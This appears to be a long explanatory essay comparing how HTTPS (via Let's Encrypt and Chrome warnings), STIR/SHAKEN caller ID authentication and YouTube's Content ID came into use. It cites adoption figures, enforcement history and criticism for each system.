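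In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Facebook made HTTPS the default for all users in July. In August Wikipedia's operators wrote that the agency appeared to be targeting them and that they would speed up their move to HTTPS. They made it the default for logged-in users later that month. Yahoo Mail made HTTPS the default in January 2014. Kaufman thinks that most engineers reserved HTTPS for purchases and accounts before the disclosures, and that many more afterwards thought news sites and blogs should use it too.

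In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search rankings, though it described this as "a very lightweight signal" (quoted in Felt, Barnes and colleagues, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, 2017).

### How Let's Encrypt removed the paperwork

By then certificates were the main remaining obstacle for small sites. Kaufman, who ran several such sites, names them as the main reason for not offering HTTPS. A group at Mozilla and another at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were already working on free, automatic certificates. They joined forces in May 2013, announced Let's Encrypt in November 2014 and opened it to the public on 3 December 2015.

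Let's Encrypt relies on a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), which the IETF later published as a standard. Aas and colleagues describe how it works. The owner of example.com might install Certbot, a popular program that uses ACME.

1. Certbot creates an account key and registers its public half with Let's Encrypt. It signs its later messages with the private half, so no password is necessary.
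2. Certbot sends an order listing the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value and a choice of challenges, each a way to prove control of the domain.
4. In the usual challenge, Certbot puts a file containing the random value at a prescribed location on the website and reports that it is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file over the internet. Finding the right value there shows that the applicant can publish on that site.
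6. Certbot sends the public key that the site will use, Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for it, and Certbot installs the certificate on the server.

An applicant can instead publish the random value in the domain's DNS records, or have the server present it while setting up an encrypted connection. Let's Encrypt requires the DNS method for wildcard certificates because it shows control over the whole domain. In the 90 days to 22 September 2019, 86% of successful challenges used the file and 13% used DNS.

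ACME has no separate procedure for renewal, so the software requests a new certificate before the old one runs out. Let's Encrypt limits each certificate to 90 days, which is short enough that few people would want to renew by hand. Only 2.9% of renewals happened after the previous certificate had expired.

Step 5 is the weak point because Let's Encrypt fetches the file over an unencrypted connection, as a new site has no certificate yet. An attacker who can redirect that traffic can get a certificate for someone else's domain. The designers also made a mistake about shared hosting. In 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén found that one of the original challenges was unsafe because many hosts let customers upload certificates for domains they didn't own. Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge immediately and later replaced it.

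Let's Encrypt spread quickly partly because browsers didn't have to change to support it. IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, had countersigned its certificates, so almost every browser accepted them from the first day. DANE, a scheme published in 2012 for authenticating servers through signed DNS records, required browsers to change first, so browser makers and server operators each waited for the other.

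Hosting companies mattered at least as much as individual site owners. About 200 of them, including Squarespace and WordPress, built Let's Encrypt into their services and could switch on HTTPS without customers having to do anything. One group of hosting brands accounted for 27% of the publicly reachable domain names on Let's Encrypt certificates. In the adoption model, this is the subsidy that lowers c0. Corporate sponsors, grants and donors paid for it, and the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt spent only about $3 million in 2018.

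### Chrome's labels and the measured rise

Google announced in September 2016 that Chrome would eventually mark every unencrypted page as "Not secure". In January 2017 Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. By October 2017 it also labelled any unencrypted page on which a visitor entered data, and all unencrypted pages in its private Incognito mode. In July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Visa and Mastercard had long required merchants to use encryption, but ordinary sites faced no browser warning that penalised them for going without it until more than 21 years after Netscape first sold encrypted servers.

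Google staged the labels because people might ignore a warning that they saw on most pages. It therefore needed to know how common HTTPS was, which is hard to measure. Felt and colleagues, who worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, give the example of two people who search for cats and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so only one load in ten, the Google page, is encrypted. The other presses the "back" button after each result and loads Google again, so about half of the loads are encrypted.

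The team therefore combined usage statistics from Chrome and Firefox users, scans of popular sites, and daily samples of traffic on a link between a Japanese research network and its internet provider. The table also includes figures from *Say "yes" to HTTPS* (October 2017), by Google's Emily Schechter.

| Share using HTTPS | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the Japanese link | about 20% (January 2014) | about 40% (January 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
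| Top 100 sites outside Google, by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| About a million sites, available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| About a million sites, by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| Top 100 sites, by default | 37% (October 2016) | 71% (October 2017) | Schechter |
| Chrome traffic on Android | 42% (October 2016) | 64% (October 2017) | Schechter |
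| Chrome traffic on Windows in Japan | 31% (October 2016) | 55% (October 2017) | Schechter |

A site uses HTTPS "by default" if it sends visitors to the encrypted version even when they request the unencrypted one. Among the million sites, 40% had HTTPS working but only 10% used it by default, so about 30% had it available without sending visitors to it. Most browsing was already safer than that, because people spend much of their time on a few large sites. Felt and colleagues expected the top sites to finish the move within a year and a half and the smaller ones to need five more years, unless a tool or hosting service produced a breakthrough.

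### Free certificates, warnings or disclosures

The events overlapped so closely that Kerschbaumer and colleagues decline to pick one as the cause. But large and small sites moved to HTTPS at different times, which allows a rough test of the possible causes.

The Snowden disclosures are the best explanation for the first stage of the move to HTTPS. Facebook, Wikipedia and Yahoo all changed their defaults within months, and Wikipedia's operators said the disclosures were why they hurried. In 2015, mostly before Let's Encrypt opened, about 30–45% of page loads in Chrome were encrypted. The disclosures probably sped up changes that were already likely, since Gmail had made HTTPS the default nine months before Firesheep and Facebook had stated the same goal in 2011.

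By January 2019 Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, had more valid certificates in circulation than all other certificate authorities combined. Yet Aas and colleagues found that these certificates protected only 3.6% of full connection set-ups among users of Firefox's test version, and no site in the Alexa top 100 used one until July 2019. Connection set-ups are an imperfect measure of page loads, since one page can involve dozens of servers. Even so, Let's Encrypt certificates cannot account for most of the rise in encrypted browsing.

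Aas and colleagues also tracked 141,000 sites that stayed in the Alexa top million throughout. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt | Monthly fall in sites without HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | none | |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 | about 1,470 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 | about 600 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 | about 1,670 |
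| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 | about 810 |

The number of holdouts fell fastest in 2017, the first year of Chrome's labels. HTTPS adoption among the top 100 sites also accelerated, rising 13 points in the eight months to October 2016 and 27 points in the eight months to October 2017, if Schechter used the same list as Felt and colleagues, as seems likely. The labels and Let's Encrypt don't easily explain the early fall in the table, which came before the labels and when hardly any of these sites had a Let's Encrypt certificate.

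Of the long-lived popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, 75% had previously had HTTPS from another CA. If that proportion holds for the 30,229 in the table, only about 7,600 first got HTTPS through Let's Encrypt, less than a fifth of the 41,780 that gave up plain HTTP. This is a rough estimate because Aas and colleagues counted the two groups differently, and it is a poor guide to small sites, most of which were new to HTTPS when they started using Let's Encrypt.

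The labels cannot explain the first half of the rise. Chrome's desktop users were already loading more than half of their pages over HTTPS in November 2016, two months before the first label, according to the Chromium Blog's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016). By then, browser makers were also pressing sites to switch by reserving new features for encrypted pages, including service workers, which let a site work offline. Felt and colleagues attribute the 2016 growth among top sites to those features and public demand, and the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms.

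Most likely, disclosures moved the largest sites, free certificates made the change feasible for small ones, and warning labels sped up popular sites that could have moved earlier. Each step also made the next easier. A warning would have been much harder to justify if sites had to pay $178 a year to remove it.

### What remains unencrypted

In *HTTPS by default* (2025), Google's Thompson, Acer and colleagues reported that 95–99% of Chrome page loads were encrypted around 2020. The share has barely changed since. Much of the remainder is visits to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. For public sites alone, the share was about 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

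Mozilla's figures are a little lower. Kerschbaumer and colleagues examined page loads by more than 140 million Firefox users between 7 January and 3 February 2025. About 92% used HTTPS, including 1.7% that the browser or the site upgraded from HTTP. Another 5.5% went to local addresses, and 2.4% were ordinary unencrypted loads.

The share varied widely between regions and countries. It was 96.8% in North America, 95.7% in Europe and 80.5% in Africa. It averaged 72.2% across ten of the world's least developed countries and was 51.2% in Sudan. Poverty alone doesn't explain these differences, since Burkina Faso, one of the ten, had the same share as Austria, 94.9%. Google's *HTTPS encryption on the web* also attributes lower shares to governments and organisations that block or degrade HTTPS, and to old devices that cannot run modern encryption.

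Since 2022 Chrome users have been able to turn on "Always Use Secure Connections", which makes the browser ask permission before it opens an unencrypted site. Only about two million people have ever turned on Firefox's equivalent, and about a third of them turned it off again. In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues announced that Chrome would make the setting the default a year later, with version 154.

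As planned, Google released Chrome 154 on 22 September 2026 with the warning on by default, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). On 21 October DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, confirmed that the warning now covered all users. They explain that the "Not secure" label was inadequate because users overlook it and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. The label also never appears when an unencrypted address immediately redirects the visitor to an encrypted one, although an attacker needs only that first moment to send the visitor somewhere else.

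Google tightened its HTTPS demands after a mild first stage, while the bulk-sender rules for email have so far stayed at a similar stage. Google could go further because little unencrypted traffic was left to warn about.

### Old sites, home routers and the power of browser makers

Many old sites have nobody to maintain them. Kerschbaumer and colleagues estimate that millions are reachable only over HTTP, and argue that blocking them would make valuable content hard to reach. They suggest blocking only unencrypted sites created after a fixed date, but admit that nobody yet knows how to determine a site's age reliably, or how to compile a list of the old ones without spying on users.

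Chrome's warning is milder, since visitors can click through it or turn it off. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome does not ask again about an approved site unless the user has stayed away for at least two weeks. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. These figures address the worry that constant warnings would teach people to ignore them, but they don't measure how many visitors turn back, which matters more to the owner of an old site.

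The lack of HTTPS is easier to justify on home routers and other local devices. Millions of routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so a CA cannot check that any one owner controls it. Chrome's default exempts local addresses for this reason, and because an attacker would have to be on the same network. Some manufacturers avoid the problem. AVM, for example, gives each of its Fritz!Box routers its own subdomain and obtains a Let's Encrypt certificate for it.

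Owners of commercial sites feared that moving to HTTPS would reduce their search traffic and advertising revenue. In 2016 Google published assurances from the retailer Wayfair, the news site CNET and the Washington Post that they had seen no meaningful loss. Google had picked these successes, but the later spread of HTTPS suggests that they were not unusual.

Let's Encrypt's critics complain most often about phishing, because fraudulent sites can get its free certificates as easily as honest sites can. Aas and colleagues reply that a certificate authority sees too little of a site's content to police it, and that refusing a certificate would penalize a whole domain for one bad page. Browsers once marked encrypted sites in a way that users could mistake for approval. They have reduced this confusion by marking unencrypted sites as unsafe instead.

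Objections to the power of browser makers are harder to answer. Google owns a leading browser, ranks search results, sells much of the web's advertising and sponsors Let's Encrypt. It decided when its browser would start warning users about unencrypted sites, and site owners had no vote. Browsers have also built in their own methods of upgrading connections to HTTPS without a common standard, though engineers from several browser makers have been drafting one.

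In defence of the HTTP warning, Google gave a year's notice, tested the change on a small share of users and contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. The five-year plateau is also good evidence that the remaining sites would not have moved by themselves.

Google has since shown that it can act much faster. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, it announced that Chrome would stop trusting a widely used type of CA key from 15 March 2027, as part of the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Sites that depend on such a key have 102 days to replace their certificates before Chrome shows visitors a full-page warning. This will be much easier for owners whose software renews certificates automatically than for those who renew them by hand.

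## Spoofed phone numbers and the law that required caller ID authentication

In December 2019, the US Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, to make them sign their calls by 30 June 2021 so that caller ID could be authenticated. The industry had agreed on a method only in 2018, so the requirement came about three years after the specification, compared with more than two decades for HTTPS.

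Caller ID displays whatever number the calling side supplies. On the old telephone network, the caller's phone company usually supplied it, and only customers with expensive switchboard equipment could set it themselves. With internet calling, software sets the number, so anyone with a computer and an account at a lax provider could enter any number and place thousands of calls for very little money.

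As with email, honest callers also use the freedom to choose what the recipient sees. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, gives the example of a business that displays its main number when it calls from another line. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 therefore banned false numbers only where the caller meant to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, and it gave the person answering no way to recognise a false number.

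By the late 2010s, a single operation could account for a large share of recorded sales calls, or robocalls. Kevin Rupy, a lawyer who has worked on tracing illegal calls since 2014, told a House subcommittee that robocalls about holidays and timeshares halved in 2017 after one FCC case (*Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, 2026). Americans filed 53,763 complaints about deceptive caller ID in 2020, the earliest year in the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). The FCC put that year's cost of wasted time, nuisance and fraud at $13.5 billion.

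### One call from end to end

The method is called STIR/SHAKEN. STIR is a set of protocols from an IETF working group, and SHAKEN is the telephone industry's specification for using them. Suppose a dental clinic with an internet phone service calls a patient.

1. The clinic's carrier decides how far it can vouch for the call. It gives level A if it put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. It gives level B if it knows the customer but has not verified the number. Level C is for a company with no relationship to the caller, such as one passing on a call from abroad.
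2. The carrier writes the calling number, its own name and the level into a small token and signs it with a private key. It attaches the token to the message that sets up the call, along with the address of the matching public key.
3. The companies in the middle pass the token along.
4. The patient's carrier fetches the key and verifies the signature. It can then use the result, with other evidence, to label or block the call.

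To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of eleven approved authorities. An industry board makes the rules for issuing and revoking these certificates. STI-GA (2026), the board's report, says the industry chose to run the system itself so that it could react quickly.

A DMARC pass depends on records that the domain's owner has published, while a Level A attestation depends on the word of the carrier that signed the call. The patient's carrier can verify which carrier gave the A, but not whether the caller qualified for it.

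This weakness helped robocalls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice reach New Hampshire voters two days before the state's 2024 primary. The calls, sent by a consultant named Steve Kramer, discouraged people from voting and showed the number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of the calls at level A because its customer had certified a right to the numbers, and Lingo did no further checks. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million and proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, which later settled.

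Careful carriers can also struggle to choose a level. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which can't easily confirm that the numbers belong to the business. Or the caller may have bought the service from a reseller several steps removed from the carrier. If the carrier cautiously assigns a low level, an honest caller may suffer. Convo, which relays calls for Deaf people through sign-language interpreters, told the FCC that its carrier intended to mark its users' calls C, and that this could get the calls blocked.

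### Where the signature disappears

The token travels inside an internet message. Older telephone equipment sets up calls with a different kind of signalling that can't carry it. If one company on the route hands the call over through such equipment, the token is lost, even if the rest of the route runs over the internet. The patient's carrier then receives the call without a signature and can't tell whether it ever had one.

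The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) describes three standards for carrying the information across these gaps. In one, neighbouring companies agree to pass some of the information along within the older signalling. In another, the clinic's carrier puts the token in an online store, and a later company on the route retrieves it. The newest, from December 2024, also uses a store, but neighbouring companies must agree on which one, and the token arrives only if every company with an older connection on the route takes part.

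No rule yet requires anyone to use these methods. Congress had exempted older networks until a workable method was "reasonably available". Since 2020 the FCC has let the owners of those networks comply either by upgrading or by showing that they take part in efforts to develop a solution, which is much less demanding than signing calls. In April 2025 it proposed to declare the methods ready and end the exemption. Companies would have two years to upgrade or adopt one of the methods, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. The proposal was still pending in May 2026.

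The cable industry's association, NCTA, objected in 2022 that a retrofit would remove the incentive to replace old equipment. The FCC agrees that replacement is better, and its proposal would let companies replace equipment instead of retrofitting it. But without a deadline, companies can postpone both.

### A deadline with exceptions

The TRACED Act of December 2019 also let the FCC grant extensions for hardship. The FCC gave carriers with 100,000 or fewer lines two extra years, until June 2023, to adopt caller ID authentication. It later shortened the extension to June 2022 for small carriers without their own network facilities, because it had found that they were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls.

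By the end of 2025, only two hardship extensions remained, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). One covers small satellite providers, and only nine companies claim it. The other covers providers that cannot obtain the credentials for signing calls. The FCC now proposes to repeal it after finding that 338 filings claimed it without adequate explanation.

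The FCC's strongest enforcement tool is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in April 2021. Every provider must file a description of how it prevents illegal calls, whether or not it signs its calls. Other providers may accept calls only from companies in the database, so a company that is removed can no longer pass calls to them. In the adoption model, this is a very large penalty for staying out.

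Getting into the database has been easy, however. It held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, when the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposed tighter checks on who may enter or return. Some filers have used other companies' stolen identities, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary of findings by the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspected illegal calls for the FCC.

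### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of carriers. In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls these carriers received from other carriers were signed, the highest share TransNexus has recorded (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026).

The share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. Yet TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports that participation was rising strongly at the time. More calls were probably losing their signatures on the way. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus says it suspects some carriers of using older routes to hide which calls they had signed. Debt collectors and other business groups have told the FCC that scammers do this too, but nobody has measured how often.

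In 2025, 85% of traffic among the seven largest carriers was signed, compared with only 17.5% among smaller carriers, according to TNS (2026), which sells call analysis to carriers. The GSMA's *TNS 2024 Robocall Investigation Report* (2024) shows that the large carriers had already reached 85% in 2023, so almost all the room for improvement is in other traffic.

### Robocalls with good signatures

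Many illegal calls are also signed. In 2025 the originating provider had signed the call in 65% of the Industry Traceback Group's investigations. This figure can't be compared directly with the 54.8% of all calls that arrive signed, because the investigations cover only suspect calls and record signing at the start of the route.

Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A-level attestation. Banking and other trade groups examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A- or B-level attestation.

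The levels still give some indication of whether a call is a robocall. In August 2026, TransNexus identified 1.6% of calls signed at level A as robocalls, compared with 3.8% at B and 7.8% at C. But the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. A call signed at A is therefore less likely to be a robocall on average, but the rating is of little use against a carrier that assigns it freely.

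The FCC names vague criteria as the primary cause of undeserved A's, then within two paragraphs calls dishonest providers the main driver. Figures from TNS for early 2025 suggest that carelessness is common too, since a carrier that verified its customers' numbers should never give an A to an invalid one. Some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers did so for 57%.

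### Complaints have fallen, most of all about false numbers

The FCC's complaint counts are the longest official series. One complaint can appear in more than one column.

| Year | Deceptive caller ID | Recorded or automated calls and junk faxes | Sales calls to Do Not Call numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
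| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

From 2021, the year of the deadline, to 2024, complaints about deceptive caller ID fell by 49%, while the other two categories fell by 25–28%. In 2024 the other two rose again, but complaints about deceptive caller ID kept falling. This pattern would fit with signing having made false numbers harder to use without doing much about unwanted calls in general.

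It is far from proof. People can complain only about false numbers that they notice. The steep fall in 2022 also coincided with the end of a campaign selling car warranties, which had placed more than 5 billion calls in three months of 2021. According to Rupy, the campaign's calls fell by 80% within 24 hours after the FCC ordered American carriers to act against them.

Robocalls also remain common. Americans received an average of 14.2 a month in early 2025, according to a figure the FCC cites from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app.

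### Whether the mandate failed

Critics can point to the law's purpose, which *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026) quotes as providing a tool "to combat robocalling abuses". Five years after the deadline, nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned, and the worst offenders sign most of their calls at the top level.

Defenders reply that authentication was never meant to block calls. According to TransNexus, the SHAKEN specification has narrower goals. It is meant to identify the company that put a call on the network in a way the company can't later deny, show how far that company vouches for the caller, and let others judge the company's reputation over time. In 2022 the FCC judged the system only by its ability to authenticate caller ID. In 2025 it asked whether to consider the effect on robocalls too, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025).

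Good evidence supports the traceability argument. Without signatures, investigators have to ask each company on the route where it got the call. A signature can lead them directly to the company that vouched for the call, and Rupy testified that this has made tracing faster. The Industry Traceback Group reported for 2022 that 95% of completed traces led to action, and that nearly 70% ended with the caller warned or cut off. But signatures are sometimes misleading. In about 1,000 of the 2025 investigations, a company further along the route had applied an A or a B, and in some cases the signer was not on the route at all.

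The argument is weaker on what happens after a call is traced. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers handle 80% of the illegal calls it has studied. If so, finding the culprits is no longer the main difficulty. The National Consumer Law Center gave the example of a provider called SK Teleco, whose calls other companies kept carrying even after tracers repeatedly told them about its scams. Numeracle blames the fact that carriers' earnings depend on how many calls they handle. A signature, like a DMARC policy of "none", protects people only if somebody acts on it.

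Fraudsters have found ways around the check. Some hack the phone systems of ordinary businesses. Others use SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and make bulk calls look like ordinary mobile ones. The Industry Traceback Group understands that SIM boxes cost more than internet calling and thinks criminals may have turned to them because their other calls were no longer getting through. That would be a success for the mandate and its enforcement, since higher costs make scams less profitable.

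In May 2026 the FCC proposed going further by requiring carriers to block unsigned internet calls that display a North American number, except for emergency and other public safety calls. Ozment and Schechter's Bob could not block unsigned mail this way. The FCC reasons that every carrier on an internet network must now sign its calls, so an unsigned call there is presumably unlawful. In 2021, when many small carriers had two more years to comply, the same rule would have blocked calls from their honest customers.

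The proposal would not cover calls that arrive over older equipment, and the FCC asks whether dishonest carriers would switch from internet connections to that equipment. The FCC also proposes to ban deliberately routing calls over the older equipment, but it would have to decide what counts as proof of intent.

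## Infringing uploads and YouTube's Content ID

YouTube could act against infringing videos on its own, whereas signed calls and authenticated email could not do much good until thousands of companies had changed their systems. It released a tool for detecting copyrighted videos in October 2007, two years and eight months after the site started in February 2005. The tool, now called Content ID, is private and has never been an open standard that other sites could implement.

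### Notice, takedown and a billion-dollar lawsuit

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, protects websites from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. To qualify for this "safe harbour", a site must promptly remove infringing material that the copyright owner reports, and must have a policy for dealing with repeat infringers. The owner has to find each copy, and another user can post the same clip soon after the site removes it.

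This worked better for sites with few uploads than for YouTube. In July 2006 the media companies Viacom and NBC Universal backed a journalist who had sued YouTube over footage of the 1992 Los Angeles riots. BetaNews' *Viacom and YouTube*, a timeline of the dispute, quotes their complaint that YouTube was shifting the whole burden of finding infringements onto copyright owners. Google bought YouTube that October for $1.65 billion. In March 2007 Viacom, which owned Comedy Central and Paramount, sued for more than $1 billion. It had counted almost 160,000 of its clips on the site, viewed over 1.5 billion times, according to InternetNews' *YouTube to ID Copyrighted Content* (2007).

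YouTube already limited uploads to ten minutes to keep out whole films and programmes. For every video it removed, it also calculated a "hash", a short code derived from the file's exact contents, and refused any later upload with the same code. Trimming a second from a clip changes its hash, so users could easily avoid the block. Dilanchian's *Beware of Google bearing copyright tips* notes that Google had licensed a music filter from Audible Magic in February 2007.

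In June 2007 Google announced tests of a more robust method with Time Warner and Disney. On 15 October it released a trial version, called YouTube Video Identification, to copyright owners.

### One claim from upload to dispute

Suppose a couple post a wedding video with a hit song playing at the reception. YouTube and *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describe what happens next.

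1. The record label has already sent YouTube a *reference file* of the song, stating which rights it owns in which countries and what YouTube should do with matches.
2. YouTube has converted the reference file into a *fingerprint*, a compact description of how the recording sounds. For films and television it can do the same with the pictures. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint still matches after someone has trimmed or re-saved the file.
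3. YouTube compares the couple's video with its stored fingerprints. It looks for the recording first and then for the melody, which lets it detect cover versions.
4. If it finds a match, it normally places a claim on the video automatically and follows the label's instruction. The label can *block* the video, *track* its viewing figures or *monetise* it, which means taking the advertising revenue. It can choose differently for each country.
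5. The couple can accept the claim, cut the song out or dispute the claim. The label then has 30 days to respond, and if it does nothing the claim lapses.
6. If the label reinstates the claim, the couple can appeal. The label then has seven days to give up the claim or file a formal DMCA removal request.
7. If YouTube removes the video, the couple can file a counter-notification. The label must then show within ten business days that it has gone to court, or YouTube restores the video.

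The publisher that owns the composition may place a second claim on the same video. Until step 7, the company that made a claim also decides whether an objection to it is valid. YouTube says it cannot determine who owns a work or whether an uploader has a licence.

### The agreement YouTube refused to join

The nearest thing to a common standard, the UGC Principles (for "user-generated content"), also appeared in October 2007. Disney's *Internet and Media Industry Leaders Unveil Principles to Foster Online Innovation* lists nine companies behind them, including Viacom, Disney, Microsoft, MySpace and the video sites Dailymotion and Veoh. Video sites were to install effective filters by the end of the year. In return, copyright owners were not to sue a site that followed all the principles in good faith, even if some infringing videos got through.

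The principles set rules of conduct, including the use of "commercially reasonable" filters, but specified no fingerprint format or shared database, so each site could use a different system. A site was to block matching videos before publication unless the owner had given other instructions, and it could block them even if the owner preferred to license them.

YouTube declined to sign. Its spokesman told Out-Law, a legal news service, that "industry-wide technology mandates are generally a bad idea" and that the young industry needed room to experiment. The largest video site therefore stayed outside the only common rules, and its own system, Content ID, became the model for similar systems that Meta and TikTok built later.

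### Whether the law forced YouTube to act

Google maintained that the DMCA did not require such a tool. *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?* (Needle, 2007) quotes Google as saying that the release went "above and beyond our legal responsibilities". The courts later gave Google considerable support. A federal appeals court held that a site loses the safe harbour only if it knows about specific infringements, or about facts that make them obvious (Cabranes, 2012). General awareness that users infringe copyright is not enough. But the court also found emails suggesting that YouTube staff had known about particular clips, and it sent the case back for further fact-finding (Midpage, *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc*). Viacom and Google settled in March 2014, and a person close to the matter said that no money changed hands (BusinessTech, *Google settles YouTube copyright case*,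 2014).

In October 2007, Viacom was seeking $1 billion in damages, more than half of what Google had paid for YouTube. The Premier League, English football's top division, had sued as well. Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, credited the lawsuit in March 2008 with moving YouTube "in the right direction". Arnórsson and colleagues also attribute Content ID to legal pressure. In the adoption model, the possible $1 billion judgment works like a penalty for not adopting, even though no court imposed it.

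### Claims by the billion

YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* reports 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021, the period the company's first transparency report covered. The table shows YouTube's numbers for 2024 and 2025, as summarised in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* and *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

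| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2.2 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Rightsholders with access | 7,703 | 7,626 |
| Rightsholders who used it | 4,564 | 4,454 |
| Share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.43% | 99.48% |
| Claims monetised | over 90% | over 90% |
| Claims disputed | about 0.54% | 0.51% |
| Disputes won by the uploader | 70% | 67% |

In 2025, active rightsholders averaged about 560,000 claims each, or some 1,500 a day, which is too many to make by hand. Software made more than 99% of claims in 2024.

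Content ID reached this scale because one operator controlled every upload. Once YouTube installed the check, it applied to all new videos, whether or not the uploaders wanted it. Content ID therefore had no period of partial adoption, unlike caller ID authentication, where an unsigned call might be genuine. For any work with a reference file, enforcement began almost as soon as the check was installed.

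The rightsholders still had to take part, and YouTube paid them to do so. A label that supplies a reference file earns money from it even if no other label joins, so it need not wait for wider adoption. Google was promoting the tool by August 2008 in *Making money on YouTube with Content ID* (2008). According to YouTube's *Content ID turns three* (2010), rightsholders who claimed their content generally more than doubled the number of views that could carry advertising. By December 2024 YouTube had paid rightsholders more than $12 billion through Content ID, up from more than $9 billion two years earlier.

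Content ID lets the owner of a song earn advertising revenue from an infringing video, so the owner can benefit when the video goes viral. YouTube benefits too, because it keeps the video and a share of the revenue. The uploader loses the revenue, which is fair if the claim is right. The email administrators whom Hu and colleagues interviewed had less incentive to act, since publishing an anti-spoofing record mostly protected strangers.

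### How many claims are wrong

Uploaders disputed about 12.8 million of 2.5 billion Content ID claims, or 0.51%, which YouTube points out is a very small share. They won about 8.7 million of those disputes, usually because the claimant withdrew or did not reply in time. A claimant who did not reply may still have been right, so not all 8.7 million claims were necessarily errors.

The low dispute rate is also weak evidence that the undisputed claims were right. Someone who earns nothing from a wedding video has little reason to object when a label runs ads on it. Others may be afraid to persist, because an appeal can end in a formal removal and a "strike" against their channel. In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. Uploaders who appealed in 2025 won 75% of the time. That year, only 10,698 claims reached the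 point at which the rightsholder had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

Arnórsson and colleagues tested the system by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. The matching was generally accurate, but Content ID flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone. They often traced the errors to incomplete or unverified information about rights. For example, YouTube does not require an expiry date for a copyright, so a claim on an old composition can continue after the work has entered the public domain. The results suggest that the true error rate is well above what the disputes show, but they don't mean that half of all ordinary claims are wrong, because the researchers chose which music to test. The paper is also a preliminary draft, and its figures may change.

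One bad reference file can lead to wrongful claims against many channels. A news channel once submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as part of its own material. Content ID then placed claims on other news channels that had used the footage, and on NASA's own channel.

*Fair use*, the American rule allowing some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and parody, is a harder problem. A fingerprint can show that a film clip appears in a review but not whether the reviewer was entitled to use it. Google conceded in 2007 that "no technology can tell legal from infringing material" without help from the owners. Public Knowledge (2007), an American digital-rights group, objected on the day of the release that the tool could restrict lawful videos. EFF, another digital-rights group, later welcomed YouTube's first transparency report but thought its main purpose was to reassure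 the big studios and labels, which had long pushed for limits at the expense of fair use.

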